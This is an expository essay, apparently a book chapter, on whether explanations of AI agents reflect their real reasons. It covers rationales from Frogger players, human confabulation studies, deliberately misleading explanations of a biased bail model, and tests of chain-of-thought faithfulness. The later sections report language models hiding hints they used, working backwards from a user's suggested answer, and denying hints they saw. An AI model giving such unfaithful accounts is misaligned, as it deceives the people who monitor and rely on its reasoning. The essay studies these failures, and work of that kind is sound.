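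Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the agent's own reasons if the tester's causal model matches the agent's and the agent meets two conditions. First, the agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses the best policy for its goals after every possible change to the environment. Second, it must keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative, so it switches when the two are tied.

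A learned agent may not meet the first condition. If an agent wanted coins but had learned to recognise them only against the wall at the end of a level, it would run past a coin in the open, and anyone applying the test would wrongly conclude that it didn't want the coin. The definition can also be too broad, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, because it applies to almost anything that adapts. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room is certain to stay warm, so by this definition it intends to keep the room warm. Ward and colleagues also consider it infeasible to check every set of outcomes.

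The test is harder to run on a language model because the tester guarantees the outcome by adding words to the prompt. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had originally intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it had not intended to teach the user. Or it may have recognised them from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm after the reminder. The edit to the delivery robot's battery reading did not have this ambiguity because it changed only one number.

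### One behaviour, many rewards

The condition that an agent chooses well for its goals matters more than it seems to. Yau and colleagues proved that a Q-value alone can't identify the outcome an agent expected, and behaviour alone leaves even more possibilities open. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover an agent's rewards from its actions, and pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good.

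*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) extended the problem to agents that may choose badly. An observer must infer both what such an agent values and how it turns those values into actions, and a mistake about one can cancel out a mistake about the other. The table gives four accounts of a parcel robot that takes the left branch of a fork, where there is a parcel.

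| What the robot values | How it chooses | Parcel on the left | Parcel moved to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels (+8) | Best option | Left | Right |
| Left turns (+8) | Best option | Left | Left |
| Avoiding parcels (−8 for each one) | Worst option | Left | Right |
| Nothing | Habit of heading for parcels | Left | Right |

Moving the parcel rules out either the account about left turns or the other three. If the robot follows the parcel, no further test of this kind can distinguish between those three. Reversing the sign of every reward also reverses the sign of every Q-value, so the best option under one account is always the worst under the other.

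Armstrong and Mindermann argue in "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" that a preference for simple accounts doesn't rule out the one in which the robot hates parcels and always chooses the worst option. That account is hardly more complex than the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, one to the robot's goal and one to how it chooses.

An observer needs to choose between these accounts to explain or change the robot's motive, but not to predict its behaviour. If an engineer increased the reward for parcels, she would expect the first robot to work harder for them, but the robot that always chooses the worst option might start to avoid them.

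The behavioural definition of intention rules out the perverse accounts by assuming that the agent chooses well, but behaviour can't confirm that assumption. If an auditor knows that the robot's training rewarded each parcel and reinforced whatever earned the most, she has good grounds to prefer the first account. An outsider explaining an opaque agent often lacks this kind of information.

### Words for an unreadable agent

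A goal or reason also has to be put into words, which a neural network's internal numbers don't provide. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati et al., 2022) argues that people and AI systems should communicate through symbols that people understand, even if the system doesn't reason with those symbols. A person who can't read the network's numbers can still ask about "the doorway" or "the key", and give advice in the same terms. On this view, people would need a separate vocabulary to communicate with the agent even if its internals were public.

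Someone has to check that the words used to explain an agent's behaviour fit it. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan et al., 2022) describes a method for agents that have a simulator of their environment. The user supplies concepts, with examples of situations where each one holds, and a classifier learns to recognise them. When the user asks why the agent didn't follow some other plan, the system tries that plan in the simulator. If a step fails, the system looks for a concept that didn't hold at that point but held whenever the same step worked.

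Suppose a user asks why a parcel robot went round a building instead of through the alley. In the simulator, the robot can't enter the alley. The system samples 20 situations in which the robot can enter it, and finds that "alley clear" holds in all of them, while "battery above half" holds in only 12. It rules out the battery condition and explains that the alley was blocked. If "alley clear" were irrelevant and true in 60% of situations, the chance of finding it in all 20 would be about 1 in 27,000. With only five situations, the chance would be 8%, which is weaker evidence. If none of the user's concepts holds in every sampled situation, the system can report that the vocabulary is incomplete and ask the user for more concepts.

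This tests whether the words describe the simulated world correctly, but not whether the robot's network represented the blocked alley or whether that representation affected its route. The robot might have gone round the building out of habit, in which case "the alley was blocked" would justify a choice it made for another reason. REX's explanations had the same weakness, though here the user at least knows that the obstacle existed in the simulation.

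Measuring how well a vocabulary predicts the agent's actions comes closer to testing the agent itself, but the obvious measure can favour the wrong words. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent at a traffic light. It gets a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow. On red, it picks left, right or down at random, since it doesn't matter which. The light is green only about 5% of the time.

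One vocabulary has the words "green" and "not green", and the other has "red" and "not red". The researchers calculate the average uncertainty about the agent's next action under each. It is lower for the second vocabulary (0.71, against 0.89 for the first), even though an explainer limited to those words couldn't mention the green light, the only light the agent earns a reward for acting on. Most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's unimportant choices on red, which the second vocabulary separates from the predictable behaviour on yellow. But that vocabulary combines yellow and green, so a copy of the agent built from it would go up on green only about one time in ten.

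## Human-style reasons and their effect on listeners

If an agent's internal process is unreadable, a designer can record the reasons people give while doing the same job, then train a program to give similar reasons for the agent's actions. Such an explanation is called a rationale. It justifies an action as a person might, without claiming to report the agent's own process. Listeners will probably find it easy to follow, but the people who supplied the reasons were explaining their own decisions rather than the agent's.

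### Remarks recorded from Frogger players

In the arcade game Frogger, the player moves a frog across a road and then across a river by jumping between floating logs. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played. The players then matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers turned these into a grammar, a set of rules for producing similar sentences, so that they would know which kind of remark suited each situation. They then trained a neural network to produce the sentences from the board, the frog's position and the move.

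The network produced the right kind of remark for 69% to 80% of held-out examples, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. These figures measure how well the remark fits what a human player would say in that situation, without reference to the agent's reasons.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network directly on players' spoken explanations of their moves. Their version of the game paused for ten seconds after each move, switched on the player's microphone and transcribed the explanation, which the player could then correct. Sixty people explained more than 2,000 moves.

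The network's input was a list of symbols for the contents of the board, plus the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. The network generated a sentence one word at a time. For a move to the right, one version produced a sentence about the frog having to avoid cars to the left and in front.

The network's input is the board, the move and the number of lives, and it contains nothing about how the agent chose. Suppose one agent moved right because that move had by far the highest Q-value, and another picked the same move at random. If the board and the number of lives were also the same, the network would receive identical input for both agents and could not give them different reasons. Deleting the network would not change how either agent plays.

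Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process", and that people who need a more accurate account may also need other kinds of explanation. But they expect rationales to be quick to produce, easy for non-experts to understand and good for rapport.

They also claim that rationales still provide insight into why an agent made a decision, which is harder to accept. REX, which built a second argument for an expert system's conclusion, at least had to account for clues from the system's reasoning. The Frogger network has no such clues, so its remarks can be right about the agent's reasons only if the agent happens to decide as a person would. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues said they chose Frogger partly because agents trained by reinforcement learning do not learn to play it like people.

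The 2019 network had two versions. The "focused-view" version received a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, because the researchers had found that a Q-learning agent could play well with only a limited view. The "complete-view" version received the whole board. If the agent sees only the window, a complete-view explanation can cite a log outside it that could not have affected the move.

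### What people liked about the remarks

In the 2017 study, 53 people imagined being stuck inside a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots make identical moves. One gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. People ranked the robot with rationales highest and the one with numbers lowest, and all differences were statistically significant. One participant said the rationales let them "get into" the robot's mind. If the numbers were the values the agent used to choose its moves, the lowest-ranked robot gave the most faithful explanations.

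In the first 2019 experiment, 128 participants each watched five moves and read three explanations of each move. One came from the network, one was the human remark that three researchers had picked as the best for that move, and one was a random remark from the recordings. Participants rated how much each explanation gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's remarks did significantly better than the random ones and worse than the best human ones on all four ratings. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random remarks are a low standard.

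Human players made the moves in the videos, and the researchers fed those moves to the network to get the rationales. No agent had made a decision for the participants to understand, so a high rating for "helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did" can only mean that the rationale was convincing. Some participants judged this by comparing the rationale with their own thinking. One asked, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

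In the second experiment, 65 people compared the two versions of the network directly.

| Question | Chose focused view | Chose complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you prefer from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you prefer from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

Most people preferred the version that was more likely to mention things the agent couldn't see. One participant wanted the extra detail after a mistake to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But a different network produced the reasoning, so correcting it would have left the fault in the agent.

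These networks were small by today's standards, and a modern language model can write smoother remarks without any recordings of players. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how convincing rationales can be now, but they show that people were willing to treat even clumsily written remarks as insight into a robot's mind.

### People misreport their reasons too

Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales by comparing them with human explanations. They argue that people don't always have full access to their reasons and may make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still accept these reasons as giving some insight.

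Psychologists have good evidence for the first part of this argument. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

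In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they gave reasons such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave a related answer would have given it anyway.

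Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in these situations explain their choice by applying a general theory about what usually causes such choices, not by observing what caused it, and that their reports are correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. In one experiment, the researchers gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies had left it out predicted almost the same effect. The readers' reports about their own reactions therefore contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

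A person who explains a choice this way is using a separate representation of her own reasons. The experiments don't show how often people do this, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

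Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raises the detection rate to no more than 26%. People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original choice, for example that she was smiling, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Participants could therefore still give their real reason after a swap. The swap also gave them false evidence about what they had chosen, which people explaining their choices don't usually face.

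More recent work suggests that people can do much better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average participant's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. People were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes.

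Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to report the weights accurately. The participants reported their own weights more accurately than the observers did, which suggests that they had information that didn't come from watching their own behaviour. But the task showed participants every relevant attribute, so Nisbett and Wilson would also expect accurate reports, though for a different reason.

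Philosophers dispute what the earlier results mean. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and that introspection concerns only the process. On that view, failing to notice that the stockings' position affected their choice would not show that people misperceive how they decide. Still, a shopper who says they chose a pair for its quality has given an unfaithful explanation if its position determined the choice.

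The human evidence is a good reason not to treat a fluent, confident explanation as proof that the speaker, whether a person or a machine, knows why it acted. It's a much weaker reason to accept invented explanations from machines. The people in the study of homes and films knew something about their choices that observers didn't, while the Frogger network has less information than an observer who has watched a whole game. Listeners can also often guess another person's reasons because people are similar to one another, but this helps less with an agent that learned from rewards. Finally, a tester can often rerun a program's choice under changed conditions, whereas a shopper can't go back and choose again with the stockings in a different order.

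### Explanations from goals and plans

Listeners have responded less enthusiastically to faithful explanations. In 2010, Broekens and colleagues tested explanations of a BDI agent that made pancakes. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, rated the usefulness and naturalness of explanations for the same 11 actions. The first group saw the goal directly above the action in the agent's goal-plan tree, the second saw the belief that had made the action possible, and the third saw the next goal or action.

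Explanations that gave the goal above the action were rated slightly higher on average, but the best type of explanation depended on the action. Participants also built their own explanations from parts of the tree, and from these the researchers concluded that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. For a step in a sequence, for example, they recommended adding the belief that made the step possible. All the explanations came from the agent's own tree, so the ratings show that people can find one true reason much more useful than another. Each group had only ten people, so the ratings are a rough guide to which reason to choose.

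*Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010) similarly asked 20 trainees which of four types of explanation they found most useful. Both studies collected opinions, which alone can't show whether an explanation helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

Winikoff measured people's trust when he tested his algorithm, which collects the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action. He analysed the answers of 104 people who read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. When the robot mixed ingredients by hand, for example, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and didn't have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it didn't have a mixer.

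The table shows median trust on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the two medians for full explanations in the opposite order, but they are the lowest in either order.) Only the difference between contrastive and full explanations was statistically significant. In two of the six situations, people who received contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had done the right thing, and in one they felt they understood it better. They didn't rate the explanations themselves as better.

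In two other situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read only what it had done. These situations were the robot flipping a pancake with a spatula and the drone heading for a charging station with a low battery. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complicated explanations can reduce trust. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

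Some of the difference in trust in the drone may come from a mismatch in how its task was described, rather than from the explanations' length. In two of the drone situations, participants read that it was delivering supplies, but the full explanation said it was guiding the responder. The contrastive explanations didn't mention the task. The pancake robot's explanations had no such mismatch, but the contrastive ones still did better.

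At the end of the survey, all participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two, again the spatula and the charging station, with no significant preference in the others. The drone's contrastive explanation was that it moved "instead of charging the battery" because it wasn't at the station yet, which is true but leaves out the low battery. The robot's contrastive explanation compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that participants in the spatula case had a different alternative in mind, and recommends letting users specify the alternative themselves.

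### Liking, predicting and relying

Winikoff describes the systems in his experiment as trustworthy, so he could count higher trust as an improvement. The experiment couldn't show whether the explanations would also have helped people notice a mistake. To test that, a researcher has to include cases where the system is wrong.

Suppose a system gives good advice in 80 cases out of 100, and two groups of users receive different explanations with it.

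| Explanation (invented) | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Users' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 4 + 19 = 23 |
| B | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Users with explanation A follow the system 95 times and users with explanation B follow it 75 times, so A would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire. But users with A follow good and bad advice equally often, which means the explanation hasn't helped them tell the two apart. Users with B trust the system less but make fewer mistakes.

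Predicting an agent is another separate ability, which a researcher can measure by describing a new situation and asking people what the agent will do. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, explanations helped people describe the agent but not predict it. Someone can predict an agent's action perfectly and still not know whether it will be good.

Researchers therefore need separate measures of whether people like an explanation, whether it improves predictions, and whether it leads to sensible reliance. None of these measures establishes that the explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random punctuation shows.

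### Trust in a biased system

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested what happens when an explanation makes a bad system look good. They built a program that used race and gender to label defendants "risky" or "not risky" to help with bail decisions. They then produced an explanation that left out race and gender and relied on facts that experts would expect to see, such as whether the defendant had been in jail before.

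To find this explanation, they adapted a method that searches for short if-then rules that match the program's labels as often as possible. They banned rules that mentioned race or gender and rewarded rules that used the expected facts. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program if they saw this explanation than if they saw the program's actual rules. If that figure compares the proportions of people who trusted the program, at most about one in ten of those who saw the actual rules trusted it.

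The misleading rules could still score well on the standard measure of quality, which Lakkaraju and Bastani call fidelity. They use the word differently from the builders of expert systems. For them, fidelity measures how closely the explanation's outputs match the program's:

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

B is the program, E is the explanation, and L(E, B) is the average error when E is used in place of B. If every wrong label counts as one error, L is the share of cases where E and B give different labels. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading.

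When facts about defendants are correlated, a rule can match a program's decisions without using the same facts as the program. Suppose a program labels everyone in one ethnic group as risky, and in the available records everyone in that group lives in the north of the city and nobody else does. The rule "if the defendant lives in the north, then risky" will match the program's label in every case, giving it a fidelity of 100%, although the program never uses addresses.

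The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that users will accept an explanation if it mentions the right facts and its error is no higher than some limit, ε₊. They show that a misleading explanation exists for an untrustworthy program whenever

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

In this condition, L(E, B) is the error of the best explanation that may use any fact, including race. The term ε_R is how often the best substitute program that avoids the banned facts disagrees with the real one, and ε_A is the extra error from also keeping those facts out of the explanation of that substitute. The total includes ε_R twice because the proof goes from the real program to the substitute and back. If L(E, B), ε_R and ε_A were 2%, 3% and 1%, the total would be 2 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 9%, so a user who tolerated 10% error could be misled.

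An expert who reads such an explanation more carefully won't find the problem, because the rules are reasonable and nearly always give the program's answer. Checking the rules against more of the same records won't reveal it either. In the example of the divided city, a tester has to run the program on someone from the ethnic group who lives in the south. The records contain no such person, so she has to invent one by changing only a defendant's address. The program will still label that defendant risky, but the explanation's rules will give a different answer.

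## Stated reasons and internal computation in language models

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to build a separate set of rules to explain their bail program, but a language model can write its own explanation. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An explanation can therefore influence the decision it explains, so it is hard to say whether a language model uses a shared representation or a separate one.

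Suppose a traveller asks a language model to book a train. The model first writes that the 9:10 is cheaper than the 8:40 and still arrives in time for the meeting, then books the 9:10. This reasoning text, written before an answer or action, is called a chain of thought. When the traveller asks why it chose that train, the model replies that the 8:40 is usually crowded.

The chain of thought was in the model's input when it chose the train, so it may have been part of the decision representation. The model wrote the remark about crowding after booking, so the remark is a post hoc explanation and can't have been part of that representation, although the same network wrote both texts.

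The earlier text may be wrong about why the model chose the 9:10, even though it came first. The network does a huge number of calculations for each token, and these may have determined the choice before it wrote anything. The later reply could still be right, if crowding affected the choice without appearing in the earlier text. Each kind of text needs its own tests, because a good result for one doesn't show that the other is accurate.

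### Planting a hint

A simple way to test a chain of thought is to introduce a cause of the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a small language model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a random option other than its first answer. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its new chain of thought mentions the professor.

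Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that chains of thought can fail this kind of test systematically. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), text that suggested an answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models mentioned fewer than 20% of the hints they used, according to the summary in *Mind the GAP* (2026). Some reasoning models have written that they saw no hints in a question while using one.

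*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more favourable result, in which three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. However, the researchers used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. The findings are compatible, because a reasoning model can mention hints more often than its predecessors and still omit most of them. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

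Some switches to a hinted answer happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose a model changes its answer to 12% of four-option questions when there is no hint, and spreads the changes evenly over the other three options. It would switch to the hinted option 4% of the time even without the hint. If it switches to that option 20% of the time when there is a hint, about one in five of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, and a chain of thought that gave the hint as the reason for them would be false. A perfectly faithful model would therefore mention the hint in about 80% of its switches.

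The test shows that a hint changed the answer, but not how. In 2025, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model has no direct way to calculate. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) contributed to each token.

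The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that the next step was to multiply by 5, but it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4, dividing it by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the reasoning ended at the new one. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, the chain of thought did report the calculation that produced the number. The model took the square root of 64 and got the right value whatever the user suggested.

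### Leaving out the hint

A chain of thought can also be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, according to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. Suppose a question asks which of four animals is best suited to the desert, and the model chooses the lizard. When a hint suggesting the camel is added, the model writes that camels store fat and lose little water, and it chooses the camel. If the hint drew attention to camels and those facts then led to the answer, the text reports real steps and omits only what prompted them. A tester could delete the facts and leave the hint, and if the model went back to the lizard, that would show that the facts had affected its answer.

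This is a fair defence of the steps in the text, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the camel instead of the lizard. The hint made the difference, and leaving it out is as misleading as the firefighter leaving out his order. *Lie to Me* similarly distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability". A model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

Searching the text for a mention of the hint can also mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The hint test is good evidence of omissions, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the text had no effect.

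### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's chains of thought to test whether the text affected its answers. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer from what was left.

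In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a TV and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The original chain of thought multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.)

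The table gives results for five of the eight sets. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the text.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
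| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Removing the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers to algebra questions, but fewer than 10% of the answers to the easier science questions. Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing it made little difference, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording.

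If the answer changes after an edit, the text helped cause the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The rewritten sentence may also have lacked a plausible mistake, though Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% contained one. A model may also settle on an answer at once and then accurately explain how it got there. They say that such reasoning can still be faithful.

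The scores also depend on the model's accuracy at the task, because accuracy alone sets bounds on how many answers can change when the reasoning is removed. On ARC Easy, the model was right about 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Even if its mistakes never coincided, it would have given the same correct answer to about 92% of the questions, so at most about 8% of its answers could change. In algebra, accuracy rose from 28% to 43% with reasoning, so at least 15% of the answers had to change.

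Lanham and colleagues measured faithfulness by how often removing a model's reasoning changed its answer, and found that it rose as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this pattern holds outside the one family of models they tested. Even if it does, a bigger model may score lower simply because it can answer more questions without written reasoning, which doesn't necessarily make the reasoning it does write less true.

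Later tests examine more than the final answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes corrupting a reasoning step, deleting everything after it, and examining the network's internal states as well as its output. This helps distinguish a real break in the reasoning from a superficial change in the answer.

### When the task needs the reasoning

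Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model's written reasoning may matter more when the model struggles to do a task without it. Others have since used this idea to defend chains of thought. They argue that if a model can't solve a problem in a single pass, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so those results are part of how it decides.

I think the difficulty of a problem makes a model's chain of thought informative only if writing out the steps lets the model solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423 with or without written steps. It wrote steps anyway and took the result from the user.

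The gain in accuracy isn't a reliable sign of how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Reasoning improved the LogiQA score by only one percentage point, yet LogiQA ranked second in how much cutting the reasoning short changed the answers. The reasoning must have turned some wrong answers into right ones and nearly as many right answers into wrong ones.

Written reasoning may also leave out an agent's goals, even when the agent needs that reasoning to plan. A model may need to write out its reasoning to fit 12 deliveries into one afternoon, and the text will then show how it made the schedule. But it may need no written reasoning to favour the customer who complained most, because choosing what to aim for can be an easy calculation within a hard task.

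### Comparing an agent's reasoning with its actions

Language models increasingly act as agents, using tools to change files, send messages or search the web. A log records each action, so researchers can compare it with the reasoning that preceded it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers paired the situation from one decision, A, with the opening part of the agent's reasoning from another, B, in which it had acted differently. They then made the agent choose an action. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave the action from B an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and the action from A only 0.13 to 0.17.

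The reasoning therefore affected the action more than the situation did. But the first 10% of the text gave B's action a probability of about 0.6, and even with 90% of it, the probability never exceeded 0.67. Most of the effect came from the first few sentences, which may have revealed the choice before the argument for it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, using an agent that moves log files. In one set of tests, the two histories in each pair differed only in whether a file started out locked or unlocked. The lock then changed once before the agent had to act, so a file that started locked was now unlocked, and vice versa. The table shows in how many pairs Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved the file.

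| Reasoning given to the agent | File is now locked | File is now unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 |

When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs, about as often as it moved an unlocked file. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history affected the action in at most two pairs. In this task, the reasoning was clearly part of the decision representation. It may still be incomplete, because the same network reads the history and writes the reasoning, and a factor missing from the reasoning may influence both the reasoning and the action.

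Agents can also make decisions that don't follow from their reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation carried out the decisions they stated, but drew the wrong conclusions from their reasoning. An explanation based on the stated decision would match the logged actions, while one based on the reasoning before it might not.

The size of this gap depended on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text. If an agent writes, "I'll share the food, because I can't afford to hoard it," a program that looks for the last phrase naming an option would record "hoard" and report a contradiction when the agent shared. Using a crude method like this instead of an explicit label for the decision changed the measured rate of inconsistency by a factor of about ten.

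*Mind the GAP* counts cases in which a model's reasoning mentions a risk but the model then makes a forbidden tool call. These cases are a safety problem, but the reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. For example, "This could expose private data, but the user needs it today" may be a true account of a bad decision. The count depends on a list of word patterns, so it can miss risks that the model describes in other words.

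*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that the plans and reasons agents give for using tools may be plausible justifications that had no effect on the outcome. The log can't show whether they had an effect, because a justification written to fit an action will match the record of that action. The transplant experiments are more informative because they change the text while keeping the situation the same.

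### Explaining a sum afterwards

Editing a model's explanation of an action it has already taken can't change the action, so a tester has to compare the explanation with the model's internal computation. Researchers made this comparison for addition in the same study as the cosine problem. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

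Their tracing instead showed one set of features estimating a total near 92 while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ended in 5. Together these gave 95. The model's account was partly right, since it had combined the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign that it had carried a 1.

More than one model adds this way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them by manipulating its turns. Schoolbooks don't teach this method, so models that learned to describe addition from schoolbooks would not report it when asked how they add.

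The researchers who traced Claude's sum attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to describe addition by imitating training text in which people explain how people add. It learns to add as training adjusts the network to make correct answers more likely. Nothing in training forces the description to match the method. The Frogger network, which learned its remarks from human players, had the same problem.

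If the model had written the same words, "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", before giving a total, the 15 and the 1 would have been in its input when it worked out the tens. A tester could then have changed the 1 to see whether the total changed.

### Consistency or faithfulness

Researchers rarely have access to a model's internal features, so they often test its after-the-fact explanations by querying it again. One method is to remove whatever the explanation cites from the input. If a model rates a film review as negative and its explanation cites the word "dull", the tester deletes the word and asks for a new rating. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such checks and found that the results depended on the model and the task.

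*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency. They compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the process that produced them, so a model can pass just by giving consistent answers.

The objection is right that passing a test doesn't prove an explanation faithful, but it groups together tests that differ in an important way. Deleting "dull" tests whether the word affected the rating, just as changing the battery reading tested whether it affected what the delivery robot did. If the rating stays the same, that is good evidence against the explanation, unless another word, such as "tedious", would have been enough to produce the rating by itself. A change in the rating shows that the word mattered, but not how the network used it.

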